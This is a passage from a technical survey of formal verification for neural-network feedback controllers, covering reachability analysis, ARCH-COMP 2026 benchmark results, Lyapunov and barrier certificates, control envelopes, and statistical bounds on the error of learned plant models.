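If the plant model is itself a network, a program can join k copies of the closed loop end to end and give the result to an ordinary verifier. The verifier then bounds the state after k steps directly from the starting set, without enclosing the state in a box at each intermediate step.

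*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) proves that unrolling never gives looser bounds than analysing one step at a time, provided the verifier solves an optimisation problem in which the constraints for different layers share no auxiliary variables. The mixed-integer encoding, the triangle relaxation and CROWN's backward substitution all meet this condition. The proof shows that the step-by-step problem allows every solution that the unrolled problem allows, plus the points that the intermediate boxes add. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad.

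Some form of this condition is necessary, because Chen and colleagues also found a counterexample. For a network that imitates a two-variable oscillator, unrolling tightened the bounds from backward substitution but loosened those from a forward version of linear bound propagation. With plain interval propagation, unrolling changes nothing, because the calculation already reduces every intermediate value to an interval. The running example would still give 1.4¹⁰.

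The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that imitates a cart and pole under an optimising controller, with steps of 0.05 seconds. The step-by-step boxes quickly became too wide to be useful, and the plot of them stops at step 8. The unrolled bounds were still informative at step 30. But computing bounds for the first eight steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time with unrolling, compared with 3.1 seconds step by step. In a second experiment, with separate networks for the plant and controller and a weaker relaxation, the bounds from both approaches became too loose after three steps.

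Chen and colleagues therefore treat the number of unrolled steps as a setting to raise as far as time and memory permit. Describing the intermediate sets with more faces can also narrow the gap. In the oscillator example, eight-sided polygons left a smaller gap than four-sided boxes.

### Splitting the starting set

Most closed-loop tools can cut the starting set into pieces and follow each piece separately, but splitting only at the start may just delay the growth. If the program in the running example follows [0, 1] alone with separate intervals, the first three enclosures are [−0.5, 0.9], [−0.9, 1.06] and about [−1.34, 1.40]. The radius at step 3 is half what it would be without the split, but it is growing again because the later sets contain both positive and negative states. If the program splits at zero at every step, each half of [−r, r] leads to an interval within [−0.9r, 0.9r],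 so the growth factor falls from 1.4 to 0.9 and the enclosures shrink.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a tool that can make such later splits. It represents the whole run as one computation graph, in which every plant function and every neuron lies between linear bounds. It first bounds the state with boxes, one step at a time. At a step where the boxes fail to prove the requirement, it computes linear bounds on the state in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. If these also fail, it can split any state variable at any step, or any neuron, and it chooses the split that it estimates will improve the final bound most.

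Akinwande and colleagues measured what the later splits contribute by allowing CLIPPER 96 pieces and comparing splits at any step with splits of the starting set alone. Splitting at any step made the final sets 1.4 times smaller for a simple car model and 1.7 times smaller for a rotating rigid body, but the runs took 25% and 15% longer, respectively.

### Working backwards from the goal

A program can also compute backward from the goal to find which earlier states lead to it. In the running example, let the goal be [−0.1, 0.1] at step 4. Stepwise zonotopes give a radius of 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18, which is too wide to prove that the state reaches the goal. But the states that reach the goal in exactly two steps are those in [−0.625, 0.625]. The zonotope enclosure after the first two steps is [−0.4225, 0.4225], which lies inside that interval, so every starting state reaches the goal at step 4.

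Whether the program should under-approximate or over-approximate the backward set depends on the requirement. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the program must under-approximate the backward set so that it contains only states certain to reach the goal. Proving that the system avoids an unsafe set requires an over-approximation, which must contain every state from which some disturbance could lead to the unsafe set. The forward enclosure must then lie inside the goal's backward set and not overlap the unsafe set's backward set.

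Networks are hard to run backwards because ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, so a single output can come from infinitely many inputs. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses optimisation instead. It encodes the plant and controller as a mixed-integer program and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the next state can be unsafe. These values define a box, which is large at first because the relaxation of the plant has to cover the entire operating region. The method then builds a tighter relaxation on that box and solves again, up to ten times. For the rigid body, this repetition made the box about 200 times smaller.

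For the goal, the best of their three methods samples points, keeps those that reach it, and fits a large box among them. A forward analysis must then confirm that the whole box reaches the goal.

FABRIC uses forward analysis for most of the run and backward analysis for the last few steps. The tests covered three systems, each with controllers of three sizes. These are the times for the largest controllers.

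| System | Forward and backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Car model | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Rigid body | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

One forward run checks both requirements, but FABRIC needs a separate backward run for each. Counting both backward runs, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the car, or about 2.2 times faster with the two smaller controllers. It was about eight times slower on TORA and twice as slow on the rigid body. Backward analysis therefore saved time on one of the three systems. Akinwande and colleagues chose by hand how to divide the steps between forward and backward analysis.

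### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for complete control loops with neural networks. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The organisers do not rank the tools, and each team tunes its own settings. The table gives selected results for three of the tools, including the number of pieces where a team reported a split. It leaves out immrax, which reported results for only five benchmarks and assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at sampling instants.

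| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12 pieces) | 65.6 s (240 pieces) |
| Rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | Not proved | 67 s (225 pieces) | 825 s (72 pieces) |
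| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 pieces) | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s (smaller starting set) | Not proved | Not proved |

#### TORA

TORA is a cart on a spring, with a weight on a rotating arm that the controller uses to steady it. Its equations are

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃,  ẋ₃ = x₄,  ẋ₄ = u,

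where x₁ and x₂ are the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ are the arm's angle and angular velocity. The controller has three hidden layers of ReLU neurons and acts once a second. The starting set is a box with sides of 0.1, centred at (0.65, −0.65, −0.35, 0.55). All four variables have to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

The arm affects the cart only weakly, so the cart's position and velocity mainly circle around zero at one radian per second. This makes TORA a good test for wrapping. If a program ignored the arm and drew a new upright box every second, each box would be cos 1 + sin 1 = 1.38 times as wide as the last, and the half-width would grow from 0.05 to 1.27 in ten seconds. The centre of the box has a velocity of 0.9 by then, so the box would pass the limit of 2 halfway through the run, although the real cart never comes close to that limit.

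CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property. CROWN-Reach split the ranges of position and velocity into 4 × 3 = 12 boxes and took 2.9 seconds. CORA took 9.0 seconds. JuliaReach had to split all four ranges, into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 boxes, and took 65.6 seconds to run them one after another. Sasaki and colleagues explain that JuliaReach's approximation error is hard to control with this ReLU network.

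The tools ranked differently on two other TORA tasks, which have smaller networks, starting sets less than a third as wide, and a goal to reach within five seconds. JuliaReach proved both without splitting, in 0.1 seconds each, while CORA and CROWN-Reach took between 2 and 7 seconds. A tool's time on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its time on another, even for the same plant.

#### Quadrotor, docking and CartPole

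The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, starting from positions and velocities anywhere within 0.4 of zero. This starting set is wide in six directions, which suits CORA's curved sets, and CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved it by cutting the set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 pieces, which took almost an hour even though it ran them in parallel. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting values within 0.004 of zero, and covering the original set would take 10¹² boxes of that size.

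No tool has solved the docking benchmark, although its plant is linear. One spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second, where d is the distance between them in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, which involves the lengths of two vectors. The starting set probably adds to it. Its closest corner is 99 metres away, where the limit is 0.403, and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates the starting speed by 2% would therefore appear to break the limit. When JuliaReach's team halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much larger margin, the tool proved the property in about 7 seconds. With the original set, CORA's enclosures also grow very large during the 40-second run, while simulated trajectories stay stable.

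CartPole is difficult mainly because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. The pole must be almost still, within 0.001 of upright, from second 8 to second 10, so a proof has to cover 500 control steps. If the bounds widen by only 1% per step, they end up 145 times as wide. No tool proved the property for the full starting set. CORA proved it after its team reduced every side of the set to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

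#### Counterexamples in continuous time

The tools also disproved some requirements. For example, three tools showed that a 12-variable aircraft model leaves its permitted region. For a plant in continuous time, a simulation does not fully prove a violation, because the simulator makes small errors when solving the differential equations. CORA and JuliaReach therefore enclose the trajectory from one bad starting point and check that the enclosure leaves the safe set. This is much easier than proving safety, because the starting set is a single point. JuliaReach took 2 seconds to do this for the aircraft.

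### The size of system that tools can handle

The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The verification competition in the previous section included networks with 67 million parameters, but its tools evaluate a network only once. A closed-loop tool has to carry its errors through dozens or hundreds of evaluations. The four tools proved, disproved and left open almost the same tasks as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the ReLU version of TORA, and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum.

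Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, with Euler approximations in place of the differential equations. Four of the requirements are false for the approximated systems, and they counted those tasks as solved if the tool finished computing its enclosures. By that measure, CLIPPER solved ten tasks, CORA eight and immrax seven. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements, one more than CORA.

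These results do not supersede those of ARCH-COMP, because the plants and hardware differ. CLIPPER failed on docking and on the quadrotor, which CORA verifies in continuous time. It was also slower than CORA on the car and on two robot navigation tasks, where the vehicle's changing heading rotates the set. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping, since CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes.

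The TORA result also conflicts with the paper's stated time step of one second. An Euler step of that length makes the cart's swing grow. From the centre of the starting set, the printed equations give x₁ = −2.65 after three steps, which is outside the limit of 2, and the controller cannot yet have affected x₁. Yet CLIPPER and four other tools reported a proof, so the experiment probably used a shorter step than the paper states.

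CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests, because the predicted improvement from splitting the states was always larger. In the car's controller, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable during the first pass. Most of the error came from relaxing the plant, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

The balance is different for a controller that uses images. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system whose state is just the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. A generator network turns the distance into a camera image, with random variation at every step, and a convolutional network chooses the braking force from the image and the speed. An earlier team had divided the states into 10,000 cells and unrolled up to three control steps into one network, but could not determine whether 3,868 of the cells were safe.

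CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells. One of its three methods assumes that the controller never brakes and checks whether drag alone would stop the car in time, so it doesn't analyse the network. The other 2,752 cells are still undecided after 120 hours of computation on a data-centre graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues expect that settling them will require splitting on the controller's neurons.

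## Proving that the state never leaves the safe set

A proof that the state stays safe for 20 seconds does not show that it is safe in the 21st. Suppose a designer gets the sign wrong in the running example, and the controller computes u = 0.15x instead of −0.5x, so the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.05x. If the loop takes one step per second and the state starts within 0.37 of zero, the state is still within 0.99 of zero after 20 seconds, and a tool can correctly prove that it stays in [−1, 1] for that long. One second later, the state can reach 1.03. Computing a longer tube only extends the period that the proof covers. Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of adaptive cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

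Once the state enters an invariant set, it never leaves, so the guarantee has no time limit. The starting set does not have to be invariant, as long as every trajectory from it eventually enters an invariant set.

### Joining a finite tube to an invariant set

Let E₀, E₁, …, Eₖ be the enclosures for the first k steps, all inside the safe set. If Eₖ also lies inside a safe invariant set, the state never leaves the safe set, because the enclosures cover the steps up to k and the invariant set covers the rest. The invariant set can be small and close to the set point, where the loop is nearly linear and invariance is easier to prove. Karg and Lucia's convergence proof, in which every state enters a smaller invariant set within six steps, has the same structure.

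Sometimes the tube returns to its starting set, so no separate invariant set is needed. In the two-variable loop from the second section, the unit ball is not invariant, but every state that starts in it is back inside at step 5. The same bound then applies to the next five steps, and so on, so steps 0 to 4 include every state the loop can reach from the ball. The largest distance from the origin is 2.12, at the first step. If the physical limit is 2.2, the whole unit ball is a safe starting set.

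### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A Lyapunov function V assigns an energy-like number to each state. For a loop g with equilibrium x*, it has to satisfy three conditions throughout the set under study:

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

The last condition means that V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step, so after k steps it is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. The sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ ρ} is therefore invariant if the conditions hold everywhere in it. This set is a ball when V is the distance from the centre, and the ellipsoids in the second section come from a quadratic V.

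In the running example, V(x) = x² works. The next state is 0.4x, so each step multiplies V by 0.16, and the third condition holds for any κ up to 0.84. In the two-variable loop, V = x₁²/16 + x₂² works, but the distance from zero does not. The first step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) more than doubles the distance but halves V.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. For the running example, it is the whole line. The cubic loop x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.1x³ multiplies x by 0.4 + 0.1x² at each step. This factor is below 1 only when x² < 6, so the region of attraction is the interval between −2.45 and 2.45. With V = x², any ρ below 6 gives a valid sublevel set, but requiring V to drop by at least 10% per step (κ = 0.1) lowers the limit to about 5.49. In larger systems, the region is usually impossible to calculate exactly, and a certified sublevel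 set serves as an inner approximation.

### Checking a sublevel set with a verifier that accepts only boxes

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN take a box as their input set, but a sublevel set is rarely a box. The simplest solution is to check that V falls everywhere in a surrounding box. This check fails for the cubic loop on the box [−3, 3], even though the states near zero all converge. At x = 2.8, for example, the next state is 3.3 and V rises.

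Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, avoid this with an either-or condition like the one for the unit ball in the second section. For every x in the box B, at least one of the following must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the set to be certified; or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

With ρ = 5 and κ = 0.1, the cubic loop passes.

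The state moves in jumps in discrete time, so without the requirement that g(x) lies in B, it could leave the box and land in another region where the learned V may also be low. V would decrease as required, but the guarantee would be lost because the verifier has checked nothing outside the box. When V decreases and g(x) lies in B, the next state is in the box and has a value below ρ, so it is again in the certified set, {x in B : V(x) < ρ}.

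This set may touch the sides of the box. Earlier methods did not allow this and looked for the largest sublevel set that fits inside. Yang and colleagues illustrate the area lost to that restriction with a two-variable loop that shrinks every state by 10% per step, with V equal to the squared distance from zero. The new condition certifies the whole square [−1, 1]², while the older approach certifies only the circle inside it, which has 79% of the area. Yang and colleagues use bisection to find the largest ρ that satisfies the condition.

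In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) instead prevent escapes by drawing a second box, large enough to contain every successor of a state in the first, and choosing ρ below the lowest value of V in the ring between the boxes. A state could then jump into the ring only if V rose, which contradicts the proof that V falls. They then enlarge the first box ring by ring, checking only the new ring each time, until a check fails.

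### The difficulty at the equilibrium

Both V(x) and V(g(x)) are zero at the equilibrium, so the margin that the verifier has to detect vanishes there. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) describes how points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium therefore look like possible counterexamples.

The running example shows why further splitting does not help. If x lies in [−δ, δ], then V(x) is between 0 and δ², and V(g(x)) is between 0 and 0.16δ². Separate interval bounds therefore allow V to rise by 0.16δ², however small δ is. Away from zero, an interval [a, b] with a > 0 passes if 0.16b² < a², or equivalently b < 2.5a. About ten intervals on each side cover the range from 1 down to 0.0001, but no finite number of them reaches zero.

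Cutting the box exactly at the equilibrium can help. With V = |x| and linear bounds, the change in V on [0, 1] is exactly −0.6x, which is never positive. Yang and colleagues therefore modified α,β-CROWN to favour cuts at the equilibrium. But a curved plant or a curved V usually leaves some slack, so researchers have to treat the neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately.

One option is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. They acknowledge that this can prove only practical stability, meaning that the state comes close to the equilibrium but may not converge to it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁, instead of the small rectangle used in earlier work. Its continuous-time theorem shows that every trajectory from the larger set V ≤ c₂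 enters the small one in finite time and never leaves it. This is enough if the small set is within the machine's tolerance, such as a few millimetres around a hovering position.

To prove full convergence, engineers can analyse the neighbourhood by hand. For the cubic loop with V = x², the change in V over one step is

−0.84x² + 0.08x⁴ + 0.01x⁶.

For |x| ≤ 1, the last two terms total at most 0.09x², so V falls by at least 0.75x² and the verifier needs to check only the states farther out. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) divides the verification of neural Lyapunov functions in the same way, using an analytic bound near the origin and a solver for the surrounding shell. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) includes a quadratic term in V that guarantees a decrease near the origin.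 In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the task is to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. The eigenvalues of the linearised loop establish stability near that height, and dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, checks the remaining states.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) uses an exact method for Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks. Such a function V is linear on each of many regions, and the program proves asymptotic stability, which includes convergence, by showing that V decreases in every region.

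### Continuous time and barrier functions

If the plant follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x), with the controller included in f, then the Lyapunov condition concerns the rate at which V changes:

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x).

The left side is the slope of V in the direction the state moves. Trajectories are now continuous, so a state can leave the box only by crossing one of its sides. The verifier replaces the condition on g(x) with a check that the motion does not point outwards wherever the sublevel set touches a side. On the side x₁ = 2, for example, ẋ₁ must be zero or negative.

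A barrier function proves invariance without convergence. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues give the condition

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. The state may approach the boundary, but the permitted speed shrinks to zero as it gets there. Consider a car that approaches a stop line at a speed, in metres per second, equal to half its remaining distance in metres. If h is that distance, then h falls at a rate of 0.5h, and the condition holds with α = 0.5. The car gets ever closer to the line and never crosses it.

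Any Lyapunov function V gives a barrier function, h = ρ − V. Barrier functions are more general because they do not need an equilibrium, so they suit vehicles that keep moving. The verifier again works on a surrounding box and checks that, at every point x in the box, either h(x) < 0 or the barrier condition holds.

A control barrier function requires only that some permitted action satisfies the condition in each safe state. If the action enters the plant equation linearly and the permitted actions form a polytope, the best action is at a corner, so the verifier needs to check only the corners. A successful check proves that a safe action exists, but not that the network chooses it.

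### The gap between control samples

A proof in continuous time assumes that the command changes continuously, but most controllers hold it between sampling instants, so the result may not apply to them. For example, if the plant is ẋ = u and the controller sets u = −x continuously, V = x² keeps falling, but if the controller holds each command for three seconds, the state moves from x to x − 3x = −2x, and its distance from zero doubles with every command.

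A discrete-time proof has the opposite weakness, because it covers the state only at the sampling instants. Without the influence of its rotating arm, the TORA cart from the previous section would swing back and forth on its spring once about every 6.3 seconds. A controller that sampled it once per swing would always measure the same state, even though the cart travelled from one extreme to the other between samples.

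An engineer can close the gap by enclosing the motion within each control period, as the tools in the previous section do, or by adding a margin for it, as Song and colleagues do. The discrete-time experiments below do neither, and most use Euler approximations with steps of 0.05 seconds.

### Recent experiments

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) use the box condition of Yang and colleagues but train the networks to be easier to verify. The table compares the two methods. Region sizes are volumes in each system's units, so they can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the share of the surrounding box that Shi and colleagues certified.

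| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues: time, region | Shi and colleagues: time, region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Path tracking, large steering range | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 | 58% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | No result | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | No result | 16 s, 47 | 0.9% |
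| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

The small shares in the lower rows partly reflect the number of dimensions. A box that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box can still be 46% as wide in every direction. In the lidar task, the controller does not receive the state, so a second network estimates it. Its eight variables are the four true states and the errors in their estimates.

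These extra dimensions are the main reason verification becomes harder, since the controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. The verifier started from the partition of the box made during training and examined 12 parts for the pendulum, 154 million for the quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. Without that partition, the lidar run did not finish in 12 hours. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their work, like earlier work in the field, is limited to systems with few state variables.

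Continuous-time proofs are slower because linear relaxations poorly bound the products of the gradient of V and the plant's motion. In 2025, Li and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to verify six two-variable tasks in 3 to 4 seconds each, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. Verifying the cart and pole took α,β-CROWN 21 hours, but the certified region was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one.

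For the six-variable quadrotor, they proved invariance, meaning that the state stays inside a sublevel set of V, but not that the quadrotor settles at its hovering position. The proof took 58 hours. A continuous-time trajectory cannot jump over the set's boundary, so they only had to check a thin shell around it, where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. They have no proof for a 12-variable quadrotor. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions.

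Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested two systems with two variables each. Their pendulum has the same parameters, torque limit and initial box as the large-torque pendulum in the table. With their best neural Lyapunov function, the certified region averaged 132, compared with 505 for Shi and colleagues. The controllers differ, but part of the gap probably arises because Ledesma Martin and Pauli's sublevel set has to fit inside the box. Enlarging the box from ±12 to about ±28 raised their average to 821 without retraining. The whole process, including training, took about four minutes.

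A neural Lyapunov function does not always give the largest region. On the path-tracking task, a quadratic function certified an average area of 56 after enlargement, compared with 24 for the best neural function.

### Proofs through a control envelope

All of these methods search for a certificate for one particular network. The method of Teuber and colleagues, introduced in the fourth section, instead reuses a safety proof that specialists have already completed for a control envelope. Such proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix control decisions with differential equations. The central statement has the form

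initial conditions → [(controller; plant)*] safe.

The formula means that if the initial conditions hold, the state is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller picks an action and the plant then moves. The star in the formula allows unlimited repetition, so the proof covers any length of time. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof.

A simplified car-following example shows what an envelope contains. Let p be the distance to the car in front, v the closing speed and B the strongest braking. The car can still avoid a collision if p > v²/(2B), and this inequality serves as the invariant. Suppose that up to T seconds can pass before the next decision. An acceleration a ≥ 0 is then permitted only if enough distance will remain to brake afterwards:

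p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with B = 5 and T = 0.5, the car needs more than 15 metres to keep its speed and more than 17.35 metres to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. At 15 metres or less, it has to brake. The differential equations cover the motion between decisions, so the proof also holds between samples.

The tool ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the action. The network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but for which the network's action violates the formula. Teuber and colleagues run this search with Mosaic. They prove that if no such state exists, the envelope's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

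The result assumes that someone has already found and proved an envelope, that the plant obeys the model's equations, and that the controller decides at least every T seconds. The theorem covers most common activation functions, but the software handles only ReLU networks. An envelope may also forbid some safe actions, so a safe network can fail the check.

The method produced an answer for adaptive cruise control in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. For a simulated airship in changing wind, it showed that a controller with very good average performance was unsafe in large parts of the input space. The failures required unlikely wind sequences that ordinary simulation had missed.

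The main test used networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLU neurons, that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with an intruder in level flight between 6 and 40 seconds away. They proved two cases, "do not climb" and "do not descend", safe for unlimited time, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one of these cases, the system had told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then told the pilot to descend at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

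The two safe results exclude the "clear of conflict" advisory, which the network gives when it advises no action. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples in those two cases as well.

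## Allowing for the difference between the learned model and the real system

The proofs so far take the plant equation as given, so if that equation is a learned model, they cover only the model. This is true of the drone proofs in the lsnc_relu benchmark and of the certificate for an energy-based drone model in the next section. To extend such a proof to the real system, an engineer needs a bound on the model's error.

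### What carries a certificate over to the plant

Let g be the closed loop with the learned model in place of the plant, and suppose that the real next state is never more than ε from g(x) when x lies in the ball of radius r around zero. Error radii add, as in the second section, so the real next state is at most ‖g(x)‖ + ε from zero. It therefore stays in the ball if

sup‖g(x)‖ + ε ≤ r,

where sup is the least upper bound over all x in the ball. Any upper bound from a verifier can take its place. The limit ε has to hold only inside the ball, because the state never leaves it.

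In *System-level Safety Guard*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) use the same condition for sets of other shapes. They add every possible error to every possible prediction and require the enlarged set to lie inside the safe set. Sensor noise and actuator errors enlarge the network's input set in the same way. Over several steps, each enlarged set becomes the input set for the next step. They assume the size of the error.

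In the running example, suppose a network has learned the plant equation 0.9x + u from data. The table shows how much model error each of the earlier one-step bounds can tolerate on [−1, 1].

| Method | One-step bound | Largest tolerable ε | Final radius if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.4 | None | No limit |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Zonotope | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.143 |
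| Exact | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 |

The bounds 0.9 and 0.4 both prove invariance for a perfect model, but the exact bound, 0.4, allows six times as much model error. The last column uses the limit e/(1 − m) from the fifth section, with e = 0.05 and the one-step bound as m. With m = 0.4, the state ends within 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, of the centre.

With ε = 0.05, no proof can guarantee that the state converges closer to zero than 0.083, because the real loop might be x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.05, which settles at 0.083. The same limit applies to proofs that use Lyapunov functions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) requires V(g(x)) + L_V·ε ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V. With V = |x| and g(x) = 0.4x, the left side is 0.4|x| + 0.05, so the condition fails for every κ when |x| is below 0.083.

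### A bound from samples and a Lipschitz constant

A residual is the difference between a prediction and the measured outcome. Residuals reveal the error at the sampled points, and a bound for the points between them needs a limit on how fast the error can change. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the error, and suppose that every point in the region lies within a distance b of some sample. The error at any point then differs from the error at the nearest sample by at most Lb. Knuth and colleagues therefore use

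ε = largest residual + L·b.

With a largest residual of 0.01, L = 2 and b = 0.02, this gives 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05, the value in the table. On [−1, 1], 50 evenly spaced samples are enough for b = 0.02. Covering six such variables at the same density, with distance measured by the maximum norm, would take 50⁶ samples, or about 16 billion.

The samples alone do not determine L. A plant could match the model at all 50 points and still jump between two of them, for instance because a joint sticks at one angle. The steepest slope between samples is therefore only a lower bound on L. An upper bound is the sum of the plant's and the model's Lipschitz constants. A program can bound the model's constant from its weights, but the plant's has to come from physical knowledge or a statistical estimate.

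Knuth and colleagues estimate L with extreme value theory. They compute the slope of the error between random pairs of points, keep the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with an upper end point to these maxima. Their estimate is that end point plus a margin. It exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability, which was 97.5% in their tests. Strictly, this holds only as the batches become infinitely large. The samples must be independent and the plant must be deterministic, because noise can produce two outputs for the same input and so an infinite slope. Their full guarantee uses three such constants, so its probability is 0.975³, or about 93%. If all three estimates are right, the guarantee holds for all time.

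For a simulated system with two state variables, training the model on 9,000 samples and using another 1,000 to estimate L gave ε = 0.215. The largest deviation from the planned path in 70 runs was 0.199, so the bound was tight. For the quadrotor from the second section, ε was 0.134 even with ten million samples, while the largest deviation was about 0.01.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several networks and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of error. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) train five networks. They use the average prediction as the model and three standard deviations on either side as the error bound, which varies with the state and the action.

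They prove that the computed safe set is valid if the true error lies within these bounds at every state. They rightly call the bounds heuristic. The interval always contains all five predictions, since none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, but the plant may still lie outside it because networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues looked for states from which a pendulum can stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the ensemble's safe set lay entirely inside the true one, but the set computed from the average prediction alone included unsafe states. They also tried a 95% bound from conformal prediction (described next), with 5,000 calibration samples. This left the safe set empty, because a single bound for every state has to cover the states where the model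 is least accurate.

They then tested a small wheeled robot carrying a load. A controller that relied on the average prediction let the robot leave the test area from both starting states tried. The controller that allowed for disagreement among the predictions kept it inside when it started from two nearby states. These results are encouraging, but four runs are not much evidence.

### Conformal prediction

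Conformal prediction gives an error bound with a known failure rate and does not require L or a noise-free plant. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, apply it to a model's error over whole trajectories. The engineer runs the machine n times from random starting states and records the largest model error in each run. If another run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. That error is therefore at most the k-th smallest recorded error with probability at least 1 − α, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 200 runs and α = 0.1, k is 181.

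This 90% is an average over all the sets of 200 runs the engineer could have recorded, and an unlucky set gives less. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With δ = 0.1, the engineer has to use the 196th smallest error instead of the 181st. They tested this on a simulated pendulum, with 200 five-second runs per round. Calibrating the bound once worked well, while a controller that ignored the model error failed to stabilise the pendulum.

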